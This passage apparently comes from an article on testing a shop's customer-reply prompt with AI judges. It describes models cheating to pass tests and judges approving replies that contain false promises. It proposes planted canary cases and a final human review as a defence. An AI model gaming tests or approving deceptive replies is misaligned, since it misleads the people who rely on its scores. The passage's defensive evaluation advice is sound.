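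If both judges report a large gain, the shop still has Zhou's problem. Wahi plants test cases that a model can't pass without cheating, so a perfect score is a warning sign. The shop can adapt this idea by adding a few well-written replies that contain false promises to the held-out judge's batch. If the judge passes them, its approval is very weak evidence that the new prompt is better, and an employee with the returns manual has to decide whether it is.
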